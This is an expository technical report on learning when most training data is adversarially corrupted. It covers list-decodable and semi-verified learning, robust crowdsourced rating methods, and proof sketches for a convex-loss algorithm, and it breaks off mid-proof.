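# Minimizing expected convex loss when most of the data is corrupted

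## The problem and the two ways to solve it

Most methods in statistics and machine learning fit a model by choosing the parameter that minimizes the average error on the available data. This works when the available data resemble the data the model will later be used on. Robust statistics studies what a learner can still do when some of the available data do not, because a sensor is faulty, a paid labeller clicks at random, or someone has planted false records to make the model fail. The field has mostly assumed that the bad data are a minority. This report covers the case where the good data are a minority, possibly a small one, and the learner does not know which points are good.

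Mostly corrupted data is more common than it sounds. A fixed budget can often buy either a small set of carefully checked data or a much larger set of doubtful quality. Clustering has the same structure, since in a population of ten equal groups, nine tenths of the data come from outside any given group and act as corruption when learning about it. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016), presented at the STOC theory conference in 2017, stated the problem in a general form and gave an algorithm that covers many learning tasks.

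### Losses, good functions and an adversary

A loss function takes a parameter w, which is a vector of d real numbers, and returns a number that is large when w fits badly. Each data point supplies one such function, so n data points supply functions f₁, …, fₙ. Three familiar tasks look like this, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length and ⟨w, x⟩ is the inner product of two vectors:

| Task | Data point | Loss fᵢ(w) | Gradient |
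|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a mean | xᵢ | ‖w − xᵢ‖² | 2(w − xᵢ) |
| Linear regression | xᵢ with a real number yᵢ | (yᵢ − ⟨w, xᵢ⟩)² | −2(yᵢ − ⟨w, xᵢ⟩)xᵢ |
| Logistic classification | xᵢ with a label yᵢ of +1 or −1 | log(1 + exp(−yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩)) | −yᵢxᵢ / (1 + exp(yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩)) |

The gradient is the vector of slopes of the loss at w, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. All three losses are convex, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. If no small step from w lowers a convex loss, no large step does either. Averages of convex functions are also convex, so ordinary fitting is computationally easy. Convexity matters more than usual here because some natural non-convex losses are intractable to minimize when data is corrupted. Charikar and colleagues cite two 2009 results, by Guruswami and Raghavendra and by Feldman and colleagues,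 showing that learning a half-space (a linear yes-or-no rule) is NP-hard when any constant fraction of the data is bad.

Of the n functions, an unknown good set of alpha·n came independently from the target distribution p*. The goal is to find a parameter w with low population loss f-bar(w), which is the average of f(w) over p*. The minimizer of the population loss is w*, and the excess loss of an answer w is f-bar(w) minus f-bar(w*). For squared distance, f-bar(w) equals ‖w − mu‖² plus a term that does not involve w, where mu is the mean of the target distribution, so the excess loss is the squared distance from the answer to the true mean. The parameters must lie in a convex set, and the radius r is the largest length of any vector in that set.

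An adversary picks the other (1 − alpha)·n functions after seeing the good ones, and may pick any convex functions. This is still the standard model. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) defines it in nearly the same words for data points. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025), which applies the 2017 theorem to a different problem, states that the bad samples may also depend on the learner's algorithm, so the defence does not rely on keeping the algorithm secret.

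The adversary cannot delete or edit good functions, though. Some earlier work allowed this by drawing n points from the target distribution and then letting the adversary overwrite (1 − alpha)·n of them, so that it could choose which good points survived. Charikar and colleagues calculate that their error bounds grow by at most a factor of 1/√alpha under this harsher rule, which is a factor of two when a quarter of the data is good. Their bounds depend on the good functions only through the spectral norm bound S, which is the largest spread of those functions' gradients around the population average, in any single direction and at any permitted parameter. Discarding functions can increase S only by a limited amount.

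### What goes wrong with the average

When the loss is squared distance, the parameter that minimizes the average loss is the mean of the points. Suppose 99 of 100 points are good and their sum is s. An adversary who has seen them can make the learner answer any value v by submitting 100v − s as the last point, because the mean of all 100 points is then exactly v. For example, if the good points lie on a line and sum to zero, a bad point at 5,000 makes the mean 50.

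One corrupted example can also ruin the fit under the other two losses. In linear regression, an example with a very large x and a suitably chosen y forces the fitted w close to the plane ⟨w, x⟩ = y, regardless of the other examples. In logistic classification, one mislabelled point very far out in the direction of w* gives a high loss to every parameter with a substantial component in that direction, so the fitted parameter has no such component. Capping the radius does not help much, since the adversary can still move a fitted mean to any point within the cap.

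A point at 5,000 is easy to spot, and on a line it barely affects the median. In many dimensions, the bad points may not stand out. Suppose the good points are normally distributed with standard deviation sigma in each of 10,000 coordinates. A typical good point then lies about 100 sigma from the mean, because small deviations in 10,000 coordinates add up. Now suppose a tenth of the data is bad, and each bad point sits about sigma above the mean in every coordinate. The bad points are also about 100 sigma from the mean, so distance alone doesn't distinguish them from good points. Yet they shift the median of every coordinate by about 0.14 sigma in the same direction. The vector of medians therefore ends up 14 sigma from the true mean, an error that grows with the square root of the dimension.

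Removing this growth was the main advance in robust statistics just before the 2017 paper. According to Charikar and colleagues, Lai and colleagues (2016) could estimate a mean with error of order sigma·√log(d) when three quarters of the points are good, given a number of points proportional to d and a bound on the distribution's fourth moments. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016) removed the dependence on d entirely, with error of order sigma, but for normally distributed data and with about d³ points. In both cases the error shrinks to zero as the corrupted fraction does. Results for linear regression were weaker, as the guarantee of Bhatia and colleagues (2015) required roughly 64 out of 65 examples to be good.

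None of these guarantees holds when alpha is 1/2 or less. Charikar and colleagues knew of only one result for a general adversary in that range, apart from an early version of their own work. Hardt and Moitra (2013) had shown how to recover a low-dimensional subspace that contains the good points.

### Why no method can return one right answer

The guarantees stop at one half because an adversary who controls half of the data can make it impossible to tell which half is real. Suppose half of the data comes from the target distribution, and the adversary draws the other half from the same distribution shifted by a vector v. The data then forms two clouds of the same shape and size. If the shifted cloud were the real one and the original were the fake, the data set would look exactly the same, so any method, however much computation it uses, would return the same answers with the same probabilities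 in both cases.

No single answer is closer than ‖v‖/2 to both means. The probabilities of getting that close in the two cases therefore sum to at most one, so in at least one case the method fails to get that close at least half the time. More data does not help, because it only locates the two clouds more precisely. The adversary can make v as long as the permitted radius allows, and a learner who answers with the midpoint has an excess loss of ‖v‖²/4 in either case.

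With alpha = 1/5 the adversary can build five clouds, and more as alpha shrinks. *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares* (Raghavendra and Yau, 2019) notes the same obstruction for linear regression, where the data can be consistent with 1/alpha different linear functions.

The construction fails above one half, because two candidate good sets that each contain more than half of the points must overlap. At alpha = 3/4, they share at least half of the whole data set, or two thirds of each candidate. If neither set is widely spread, this overlap keeps their means close together, so it matters little which set is the real one.

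### A short list, or a few verified samples

Charikar and colleagues suspect that symmetries of this kind may be the only serious obstacle. If so, a learner faced with two clouds should report both means. In list-decodable learning, the learner returns at most m answers, at least one of which must be accurate to within a stated error. The five-cloud example shows that m must be at least about 1/alpha in general. The aim is a list of about that length, or at worst polynomial in 1/alpha, that does not grow with n.

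Without a limit on the list's length, the requirement would be too easy to meet, though even a long list may not contain an accurate estimate. For example, the n data points themselves form a list of candidate means, but in the 10,000-dimensional example a typical good point is still 100 sigma from the true mean.

The name comes from coding theory, where a decoder that receives a badly garbled message may return several possible originals instead of one. *A Discriminative Framework for Clustering via Similarity Functions* (Balcan, Blum and Vempala, 2008) brought the idea into learning, for the problem of grouping objects by pairwise similarity. Its example has documents on baseball, football, theoretical computer science and AI. Two documents have similarity 1 if they are on the same subject, 1/2 if they are on different sports or different computing subjects, and 0 otherwise. Someone who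 wants three groups may want to merge either the sports or the computing subjects, and the similarities fit both choices equally well. The paper therefore lets the algorithm propose a small number of clusterings, from which a user picks one.

Their framework also tolerated some adversarial data, but Charikar and colleagues point out that the bad fraction had to be small, about one over the number of clusters, and that the length of the list typically grew very rapidly with the dimension. The 2017 paper extended the setting to general convex losses, and the length of its list depends only on alpha when the losses curve upward strongly enough.

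Charikar and colleagues offer an intuition for why a short list is possible even when an adversary controls, say, 90 per cent of the data. Bad data that resemble the good data bias the answer only a little, while the learner can separate very different data into a cluster of their own, which adds one entry to the list. The list stays short because the adversary has only enough points to build a limited number of convincing clusters.

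The alternative is to break the tie with outside information. In semi-verified learning, which Charikar and colleagues introduced, the learner receives the same n untrusted points plus k verified samples known to come from the target distribution, and must return one accurate answer. They named it after semi-supervised learning, in which a large unlabelled data set reduces the number of labels a learner needs. Here a large untrusted data set is meant to reduce the number of verified samples needed. In the example of the two clouds, one verified sample is usually enough, because the cloud it lands in is usually the right one.

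The interesting case is when the k verified samples are far too few to solve the problem alone. Their average has an error of about sigma·√(d/k), which is 22 sigma for 20 samples in 10,000 dimensions. A learner that ignored the untrusted data would need a number of verified samples proportional to d. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) and *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) later applied the model to crowdsourcing, where it is practical to check only a few answers by hand.

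### Turning one kind of solution into the other

Charikar and colleagues argue informally that a method for either model yields a method for the other. The two conversions require very different resources.

Suppose first that a learner has a list of m candidates. It can score each candidate by its average loss on the verified samples and keep the best. The chance that an average is far from its true value falls exponentially with the number of samples, so about log(m) samples are enough to keep all m averages accurate at once. The multiplier on log(m) depends on the accuracy wanted and can be large. For example, suppose the losses lie in a range of width B, and all m averages must be within 0.1·B of their true values with probability 95 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of bounded quantities, then calls for 300 verified samples for ten candidates and 530 for a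 thousand, so a list a hundred times longer needs less than twice as many samples.

Squared distance has no such fixed range, and its values fluctuate widely in high dimensions. Chen and colleagues give a complete proof for normally distributed data with unit variance that avoids this difficulty. They assume that some candidate on the list lies within epsilon of the true mean. The learner compares candidates in pairs, skipping pairs closer together than 4·epsilon. For each remaining pair, it projects the verified samples onto the line through the two candidates and picks the candidate on the same side of the midpoint as the projected samples' average.

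The good candidate should win all its comparisons, because the mean of the projected samples lies at least epsilon from the midpoint, on the good candidate's side, and their variance along a line is 1 whatever the dimension d. About log(m)/epsilon² verified samples make this reliable for every pair at once, and this number does not depend on d. The learner then returns any undefeated candidate. This candidate must be within 4·epsilon of the good one, because otherwise the two would have been compared and the returned candidate would have lost. The answer is therefore within a constant multiple of epsilon of the truth.

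In the opposite direction, suppose a method needs k verified samples and the learner has none. The learner can draw k points at random from the untrusted data, treat them as verified, run the method, and record the answer. All k points are good with probability about alpha^k, so after about (1/alpha)^k attempts, at least one recorded answer probably comes from good points only. With alpha = 0.1 and k = 3, a list of 1,000 answers includes one from an all-good triple with probability about 63 per cent, and a list of 3,000 raises this to about 95 per cent.

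In this direction, the length of the list grows exponentially with the number of verified samples. At alpha = 0.1, a method that needs one verified sample gives a list of about ten candidates, which is as short as one could hope for, while a method that needs ten gives a list of ten billion. Converting in both directions can therefore make a list much longer. An ideal list of 1/alpha candidates can be replaced by log(1/alpha) verified samples, but converting back gives a list of (1/alpha)^log(1/alpha) candidates. For alpha = 0.01, using the natural logarithm with a constant factor of one, the list grows from 100 candidates to 1.6 billion.

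A short list is therefore more valuable, and Charikar and colleagues state most of their results in that form. They can produce one only when the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward at least as fast as a fixed quadratic. For other convex losses, the untrusted data narrow the possible parameters to a small ellipse. The number of verified samples needed then depends on the shape of the ellipse and on the loss, rather than on the logarithm of the number of candidates, because an ellipse contains infinitely many.

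## Ratings from a crowd that is mostly unreliable

The general problem grew out of a practical one in crowdsourcing. A manager has a large collection of items, such as student essays or customer reviews, and wants to keep the best. Checking them all by hand takes too long, so the manager asks a crowd of workers to rate them. Some workers may click at random, and others may be promoting their own items. A majority can also be wrong in good faith. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* cites a case in which more than 60 per cent of respondents wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

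Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, gave a method that selects nearly the best items even when most workers are unreliable. If the number of workers grows with the number of items, neither the individual worker nor the manager has to do more work.

### Workers, items and a manager

In the model, n workers rate d items, where d ≥ n. Each item has a quality between 0 and 1, which is the rating the manager would give it on average. At least alpha·n workers are reliable, which in the simplest version means that their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. An adversary may control all the other workers, as in the general problem.

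Each worker rates about t random items. After the workers have finished, the manager rates about k random items, so no worker can react to the manager's ratings. The goal is to select the best fraction beta of the items, for example the best tenth. The average quality of the selection should be within epsilon of that of the true best items.

Reliable workers may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, provided they rank the items in roughly the same way. If the manager rates one item above another, the gap between the manager's ratings must be at most L times the gap between the worker's expected ratings, plus a small slack. Suppose the manager rates every item 0 or 1, and each reliable worker agrees with probability 3/5. The worker's expected rating is then 3/5 for an item the manager rates 1 and 2/5 for an item the manager rates 0. The worker's gap is 1/5 and the manager's is 1, so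 L is 5 and the slack is 0. The guaranteed error is (L + 1)·epsilon plus the slack, which is 6·epsilon in this example.

When alpha is below 1/2, the manager has to check something, because the adversaries can copy the reliable workers' behaviour with the items shuffled. This is the same problem as with the two clouds.

Steinhardt and colleagues note that earlier work typically made stronger assumptions, for instance that all workers follow a simple statistical model. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) tested such models by randomizing the labels of up to half of the annotators in one data set, just short of the corrupted majority considered here. It found that the models' advantage over a majority vote grew with the number of corrupted annotators. Colluding workers are a harder test, because they can form a group that looks as coherent as the reliable one.

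### Finding groups of workers who agree

The method works because reliable workers roughly agree about the best items, so they form a group of at least alpha·n workers with similar opinions. The crowd can contain at most 1/alpha separate groups of that size, and the manager can find out which one to trust by rating a few items.

This is difficult because the workers' ratings hardly overlap. If each worker rates 20 of 100,000 items, only about one pair of workers in 250 has an item in common. Comparing workers two at a time therefore won't work, and the method has to use the whole table of ratings at once.

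Let A be the matrix of ratings, with a row for each worker, a column for each item, and a zero for each missing rating. The method computes a second matrix M of the same shape, whose row i marks the items that worker i would probably place in the top fraction beta. It chooses M to

maximize Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼMᵢⱼ

subject to 0 ≤ Mᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every entry,

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ ≤ beta·d for every worker i, and

‖M‖∗ ≤ (2/(alpha·epsilon))·√(alpha·beta·n·d).

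The last line limits the trace norm (or nuclear norm) of M, which is the sum of its singular values. If all the rows of a matrix follow a few shared patterns, only a few of its singular values are nonzero. A limit on the trace norm therefore favours solutions in which many workers share a top list. This limit keeps the problem convex, which a direct limit on the number of patterns would not, and standard software can solve it as a semidefinite program (a convex problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues).

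Without this limit, each row of M would mark the items its worker happened to rate highly. But the limit must be loose enough to allow the true answer. If the reliable workers have identical top lists, their part of M is a block of ones with alpha·n rows and beta·d columns, whose trace norm is √(alpha·beta·n·d). The adversaries can fill the rest of the matrix with shuffled copies of this block, giving about 1/alpha blocks in all. The limit includes the factor 1/alpha because nothing in the ratings identifies the real block, so it must allow all of them.

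The other factor, 2/epsilon, protects the reliable workers. The trace-norm limit is the only link between one worker's row and another's, so adversaries can distort the reliable rows only by using up the limit with patterns of their own. Steinhardt and colleagues bound this distortion through the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the maximum rises as the limit is loosened. This rate falls as the limit gets looser, and the extra factor loosens the limit enough that the adversaries can remove only about a fraction epsilon of what the reliable rows could contribute. Steinhardt and colleagues do not know whether the factor is necessary or just a product of their proof.

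The limit on each row's sum blocks a different attack, in which spammers rate too many items highly. Suppose a tenth of the items are good. An honest worker rates a tenth of the items highly, while a spammer can give the top rating to a random half of all the items. Steinhardt and colleagues analyse a variant of the program that has no row limit and looks for items rated above 1/2. In their example, a block of spammers three tenths the size of the reliable group adds about 22 per cent more to the objective per unit of trace norm than the reliable group does, so the program would fit the spammers first.

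Once M is known, the method scores each row by summing the manager's ratings over the items it marks, then averages the alpha·n rows with the highest scores. Some of these rows may belong to spammers, but a spammer's row that marks good items is as useful as an honest one. The average gives every item a weight between 0 and 1. A random rounding step then includes each item with probability equal to its weight, and a second batch of manager ratings is used to screen out unlucky roundings.

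### How many ratings it takes

Up to constant factors, Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the method succeeds with probability 99 per cent when

t ≥ (d/n) / (beta·alpha³·epsilon⁴) and k ≥ log(1/(alpha·beta·epsilon)) / (beta·epsilon²).

The number of ratings each worker must give depends on the number of items only through the ratio d/n. Some such dependence is unavoidable because somebody has to rate every item. When there are equal numbers of workers and items, the requirement does not grow with n. Random errors in the ratings can change the objective by at most the largest singular value of the error matrix times the trace norm of M. With about t ratings in each row and column, that singular value is about √t, whatever the size of the matrix. The method caps the ratings per worker and per item at 2t, because a few overloaded rows or columns would make the singular value larger. The trace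 norm is at most (2/(alpha·epsilon))·√(alpha·beta)·n. The reliable workers' top items contribute about alpha·beta·t·n to the objective, and the errors must stay below a fraction epsilon of that. The error bound and this limit are both proportional to n, so n cancels, and solving for t gives a constant times 1/(beta·alpha³·epsilon⁴).

The number of items the manager must check is easier to explain. A random item lies in a given candidate selection with probability beta, so k checks provide about beta·k relevant ratings. Estimating an average to within epsilon takes about 1/epsilon² relevant ratings, so k must be about 1/(beta·epsilon²). Scoring all n rows accurately would multiply this by log(n), but the method only needs averages over alpha·n rows to be accurate, which replaces log(n) with log(1/alpha). This is close to the best possible, since any method needs on the order of 1/(beta·epsilon²)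 checks when alpha is at most beta.

The numbers of checks and ratings don't grow with the collection, but they can still be large. If alpha, beta and epsilon are all 0.1, n equals d, and the unknown constants are one, the manager checks about 6,900 items and each worker rates 100 million. A worker gains nothing by rating an item twice, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for collections of fewer than 100 million items. Steinhardt and colleagues think the workers' figure is probably not optimal, and suggest that log(1/alpha)/(min(alpha, beta)·epsilon²) ratings might be enough, which would be about 2,300 here.

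### Four answers from each evaluator

*A Data Prism* starts from the opposite end and asks how few judgements per person can be enough. The d items now have yes-or-no values, and each evaluator judges a random set of r items, where r is a count and not a radius. A fraction alpha of the evaluators are good, and each of their answers is wrong independently with probability at most p, which is below 1/2. The learner also gets the true values of some random items. Meister and Valiant prove that all but a fraction epsilon of the values can be recovered when

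r > log₍₂₋₂ₚ₎(1/alpha), or equivalently alpha > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

If each evaluator judges four items and good evaluators make no errors, the good fraction needs to exceed 1/16. For any four items, the learner collects the answers of everyone who judged exactly those four. There are 16 possible patterns of answers, and every good evaluator submits the true one. If enough people judged these items, the true pattern therefore makes up more than 1/16 of the answers, whatever the other evaluators do. The 16 shares add up to one, so at least one pattern has a share of 1/16 or less. That pattern cannot be the true one, so the learner can rule it out.

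When exactly 1/16 of the evaluators are reliable, this method fails, and so does every other. The bad evaluators can divide their answers evenly among the 15 false patterns, so that all 16 patterns are equally common for every set of four items. The data set would then look the same whatever the true values were.

If good evaluators misjudge each item with probability p, only the base of the logarithm changes, from 2 to 2(1 − p). A good evaluator gets all r answers right with probability (1 − p)^r, so the true pattern has a share of at least alpha·(1 − p)^r, which must exceed 1/2^r. For a good fraction just above 1/16, each evaluator must judge four items without noise, five at an error rate of 10 per cent, seven at 25 per cent and 16 at 40 per cent. The matching impossibility result also still holds, because at the threshold no pattern from the good evaluators has a share above 1/2^r, and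 the bad evaluators can raise every other pattern to that share.

### From forbidden patterns to answers

One forbidden pattern out of 16 gives little information, but the learner has one for every set of four items. The task is therefore a constraint-satisfaction problem, which means finding values that break none of a list of rules. *A Data Prism* first explains the algorithm for pairs.

Suppose the learner has ruled out the case where item x is true and item y is false. Then if x is true, y must be true too. Any forbidden pattern on a pair works the same way, so for each other item y, one of the two values of x determines y. One value of x therefore determines at least half of the other items. Meister and Valiant call this the optimistic value of x and the other the pessimistic value.

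The algorithm guesses that every item has its pessimistic value, and checks the guess against a random sample of verified items. If the guess matches the whole sample, it is probably right for nearly all items. If it is wrong for some item, that item has its optimistic value, and knowing this settles at least half of the remaining items. In either case, the algorithm repeats the procedure on whatever is left.

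When the rules cover sets of four items, the algorithm uses them to derive rules for smaller sets. For any three items, some pattern settles at least an eighth of the other items. The algorithm provisionally forbids that pattern, which gives a rule for every three items, and then derives rules for pairs and single items in the same way. These provisional rules may be false. When a verified item contradicts one, the algorithm returns to larger sets, checking as it goes, until it finds implications that hold. It will find them by the time it reaches the original rules on four items, because those are true.

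A few errors are unavoidable. If the only rule is that the items in each set of four are not all false, up to three items anywhere in the collection can be false. Finding them would take a number of checks proportional to d.

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the workers' and checking requirements, the costs of the two methods compare as follows, with as many workers as items for the trace-norm method and no noise for the constraint method:

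| | Trace-norm method (Steinhardt and colleagues) | Constraint method (*A Data Prism*) |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements per worker | 1/(beta·alpha³·epsilon⁴) | just over log₂(1/alpha) |
| Workers | d | d^(1 + ⌊log₂(1/alpha)⌋) |
| Items checked | 1/(beta·epsilon²) | 1/(alpha²·epsilon) |

Asking each person for only a few judgements requires an enormous crowd. A collection of 1,000 items contains 41 billion sets of four, and good evaluators must have judged each set. Far fewer evaluators are needed if the bad evaluators' answers about a set do not depend on which other sets the learner asks about. The algorithm consults only roughly d sets, so a number of evaluators nearly linear in d is then enough. The assumption is reasonable for market research, where the "bad" evaluators are customers outside the group of interest.

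The approach also requires checking many items. With alpha near 1/16 and epsilon at 0.1, the formula gives about 2,560 verified items before logarithmic factors. Meister and Valiant show that about (r·log(1/epsilon) + log(1/delta))/epsilon would be enough, where delta is the permitted probability of failure. For a delta of 0.05, that is about 120 items, but the method behind this figure appears to need time of at least d^r. They leave open whether logarithmically many judgements per person can be combined with a crowd of roughly linear size.

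### What correlations miss

Spectral methods, including the trace-norm program, look for a few patterns that explain most of a matrix. Meister and Valiant give a reason to doubt that such methods could reach their threshold. If each row of a matrix has only r known entries, some matrix of rank r fits all of them exactly. A low-rank method could therefore separate at most about r groups of evaluators, and would need about 1/r of the evaluators to be reliable, instead of 1/2^r.

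Suppose each evaluator rates four items, and one eighth of evaluators are good and noiseless. The bad evaluators reverse either exactly two of the true answers or all four, using the seven possible ways equally often. For any three items, all eight patterns of answers are then equally common, so averages and pairwise correlations, which spectral methods use, contain no information about the true answers. Yet on any four items, half of the 16 possible patterns never occur. With five or more items, only the true answers and their exact opposites fit every set of four, so verifying one item determines the answers to all the others.

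### A rater as a convex loss

The general framework of Charikar and colleagues works with a collection of loss functions rather than a table of ratings. They apply it to graphs by treating each vertex's row of connections as one data point, and a worker's row of ratings can be treated the same way. Let xᵢ be the vector of worker i's ratings, with a coordinate for each of the d items and zeros for missing ratings, and let the loss be fᵢ(w) = ‖w − xᵢ‖², where w is a list of scores for the items. The good set consists of the reliable workers, and the population loss is lowest when w is the mean of their rating vectors. Each reliable worker rates a given item with probability t/d, so this mean is t/d times the vector of true qualities. Rating the items therefore reduces to estimating a mean in d dimensions.

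The translation gives a better bound as well as generality. For squared distance, Charikar and colleagues guarantee a short list with one candidate within about S·√(log(2/alpha)/alpha) of w*, where S is the spectral norm bound. With n equal to d and the same caps on ratings, S is about √(t/(alpha·n)). Rescaling to the original ratings gives a mean squared error per item of about log(2/alpha)/(alpha²·t). Selecting the best fraction beta to within epsilon then takes about log(2/alpha)/(alpha²·beta·epsilon²) ratings per worker. If alpha, beta and epsilon are all 0.1 and the constants are one, this is about 300,000 instead of 100 million. The manager now uses the checks to pick one candidate from the list.

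The mean-estimation version loses the 2016 model's tolerance for harsh and lenient workers. Suppose the reliable workers' ratings differ by personal offsets with standard deviation s. The offsets don't change any worker's ranking, so they have no effect in the 2016 model. In the mean-estimation version they add to S, and the guaranteed error per item never falls below about s·√(log(2/alpha)/alpha), however many items each worker rates. For alpha of 0.1 this is 5.5·s, so if s is a tenth of the scale, the guarantee allows an error of more than half the scale.

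It also loses the information in joint patterns of answers, because S measures only how the good data vary along single directions. In the example with one eighth good evaluators, the guaranteed mean squared error per item is about 5.5, even with an unlimited crowd and the constants set to one. Answering 1/2 for every item would give an error of 1/4.

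## Why the algorithm works

If a statistic is nearly the same on every large subset of the good data, a learner can recover it even when bad data outnumbers the good. Charikar and colleagues give this principle as the intuition for their algorithm for general convex losses. The principle has a short proof for the mean of a set of points, but the procedure in that proof takes exponential time.

### Sets with a stable mean

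A set of at least alpha·n points is stable if every subset with at least alpha²·n/2 points has a mean within rho of the whole set's mean. Suppose the good set, which has alpha·n points, is stable. If alpha = 0.1, any twentieth of the good points, however chosen, has a mean within rho of the mean of all the good points.

A learner with unlimited time could search all subsets of the data for stable sets. It would add a stable set to a list if the set shared at most alpha²·n/2 points with each set already on the list, and it would stop when no other set qualified.

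Sets that overlap so little soon run out of points. The first set takes up at least alpha·n points, and the j-th adds at least alpha·n − (j − 1)·alpha²·n/2 new ones. Together, k sets cover at least

k·alpha·n − k(k − 1)·alpha²·n/4

points, which cannot exceed n. When alpha is 0.1, 17 sets would need 1.02·n points, so the list has at most 16. In general, the formula exceeds n when k is 2/alpha, rounded up. A longer list would contain a shorter one of exactly that length, so the list always has fewer than 2/alpha sets.

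When the search stops, the good set is either on the list or shares more than alpha²·n/2 points with some set J on the list. In the second case, these points are a large subset of both sets, so the mean of the shared points is within rho of each set's mean. The mean of J is therefore within 2·rho of the mean of the good set. This requires no assumptions about the bad points.

### From stability to S/√alpha

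Even checking a single set for stability seems to require going through exponentially many subsets. Charikar and colleagues replace the check with a stricter condition that a computer can test quickly. Let A be the matrix of inner products between the points of J, measured from their mean. For a subset T of J, let C be the matrix with a 1 wherever the row and the column both belong to T, and 0 elsewhere. The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. Then tr(AC) is the squared length of the sum of T's deviations from the mean, and tr(C) is the number of points in T. Stability therefore requires

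tr(AC) ≤ rho²·tr(C)²

for every subset with at least alpha²·n/2 points. The stricter condition covers every matrix C with no negative eigenvalues, whether or not it comes from a subset, and replaces one factor of tr(C) with its smallest permitted value, alpha²·n/2. It holds exactly when the largest eigenvalue of A is at most rho²·alpha²·n/2.

For a set of alpha·n points, that eigenvalue is alpha·n·S², where S² is the largest variance of the points in any direction. This S is essentially the spectral norm bound when the loss is half the squared distance. The smallest rho that passes the test is

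rho = √(2/alpha)·S.

At alpha = 0.1 this is 4.5·S, while a typical good point in the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions is about 100·S from the mean. The bound from the stricter condition can be loose. With plenty of normally distributed data, the mean of the most extreme twentieth in any direction is only 2.1 standard deviations from the centre.

*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) studies this kind of stability, and one of its theorems limits the loss. Suppose every subset containing at least half of a set's points has a mean within s of a fixed centre. Then some half of the set has variance at most 288·s² around that centre in every direction, whatever the dimension. The analysis can treat this half as good and the rest as bad, which halves alpha but keeps S below 17·s.

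The efficient algorithm uses an ellipse that Charikar and colleagues describe as a relaxation, representing the means of all the stable sets at once, so it doesn't have to look for the sets one at a time. If there are at most 2/alpha such means, each of length at most r, they fit in an ellipse whose squared half-axes add up to 2r²/alpha. The same quantity appears in the proof for general losses.

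### What there is to prove

The algorithm gives each function fᵢ its own parameter wᵢ and a weight cᵢ, which starts at 1. It then chooses the parameters and a matrix Y to

minimize Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ(wᵢ) + lambda·tr(Y), subject to wᵢwᵢᵀ ⪯ Y for every i.

The constraint means that Y − wᵢwᵢᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, so every wᵢ lies inside the ellipse that Y describes. The trace of Y is the sum of the ellipse's squared half-axes. The penalty lambda is √(8·alpha)·n·S/r. If the solution's trace exceeds 6r²/alpha, the algorithm lowers the weights of suspicious functions and solves the problem again.

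Let ŵᵢ and Ŷ be the final solution, and let w_avg be the average of the ŵᵢ over the good functions, weighted by cᵢ. The general theorem of Charikar and colleagues, which holds for any convex losses, states that

f-bar(w_avg) − f-bar(w*) ≤ 18·S·r/√alpha.

The learner can't compute w_avg, because it isn't told which functions are good. But it has the ellipse, which contains w_avg because an average of points in an ellipse is also in the ellipse.

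As in ordinary learning theory, the proof splits the error into two parts. The optimization error is how much worse the fitted parameters do than w* on the good functions the learner observed. The statistical error is how much better the fitted parameters do on those functions than on the target distribution.

### Optimization error: the bad losses cancel

Compare the solution with an alternative. Give every good function the parameter w*, leave the parameters of the bad functions alone, and enlarge the ellipse from Ŷ to Ŷ + w*w*ᵀ. The larger ellipse contains w* and everything that was in the old one, so the alternative satisfies all the constraints. It therefore cannot have a lower objective than the solution. The bad functions contribute the same amount to both objectives and cancel, while the trace rises by ‖w*‖². This leaves

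Σ_good cᵢ(fᵢ(ŵᵢ) − fᵢ(w*)) ≤ lambda·‖w*‖² ≤ lambda·r².

With a single shared parameter, the bad losses would not cancel, because moving that parameter to w* would change them too, and an adversary could make them increase by as much as it liked. With separate parameters, the adversary can affect the good functions only through the shape of the ellipse. It can still change that shape substantially, because a bad function equal to a huge multiple of the squared distance to some point pulls its own parameter to that point and stretches the ellipse in that direction.

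### Statistical error: overfitting needs a large ellipse

A larger ellipse makes it easier to fit the random peculiarities of each good function separately. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the gradient of fᵢ and the gradient of f-bar at some fixed parameter. By definition, √(alpha·n)·S is the largest singular value that the matrix with rows Δᵢ, one for each good function, can have at any parameter. If vectors vᵢ all lie in an ellipse Y, then

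|Σ_good cᵢ⟨Δᵢ, vᵢ⟩| ≤ alpha·n·S·√tr(Y).

This follows from the matrix Hölder inequality, which bounds the inner product of two matrices by the largest singular value of one times the trace norm of the other. The matrix with rows cᵢΔᵢ has largest singular value at most √(alpha·n)·S, because no weight exceeds 1. The matrix with rows vᵢ has trace norm at most √(alpha·n·tr(Y)), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the ellipse constraint.

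In high dimensions, the noise in different gradients tends to point in unrelated directions, so parameters that follow the noise must spread out in many directions. But an ellipse with a small trace can have only a few long axes. If the parameters could range over the whole ball of radius r, whose trace is d·r², the bound would grow with √d.

The ellipse also improves on the trace-norm limit from the crowdsourcing method. That limit applies to the whole matrix, so the good rows alone could account for all of it. The ellipse limits the trace norm of every group of rows according to its size, which reduces the bound for the good rows by a factor of √alpha.

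The next step uses convexity. A convex function never falls below its tangent planes, so for each good function

fᵢ(w_avg) − fᵢ(ŵᵢ) ≤ ⟨∇fᵢ(w_avg), w_avg − ŵᵢ⟩.

Now add these inequalities up with weights cᵢ. The weighted differences w_avg − ŵᵢ sum to zero, so subtracting the population gradient from every ∇fᵢ(w_avg) changes nothing, and the right-hand side becomes a sum of the kind just bounded. Applying the bound once to the vectors ŵᵢ, which lie in Ŷ, and once to w_avg, whose length is at most r, gives

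Σ_good cᵢ(fᵢ(w_avg) − fᵢ(ŵᵢ)) ≤ alpha·n·S·(√tr(Ŷ) + r).

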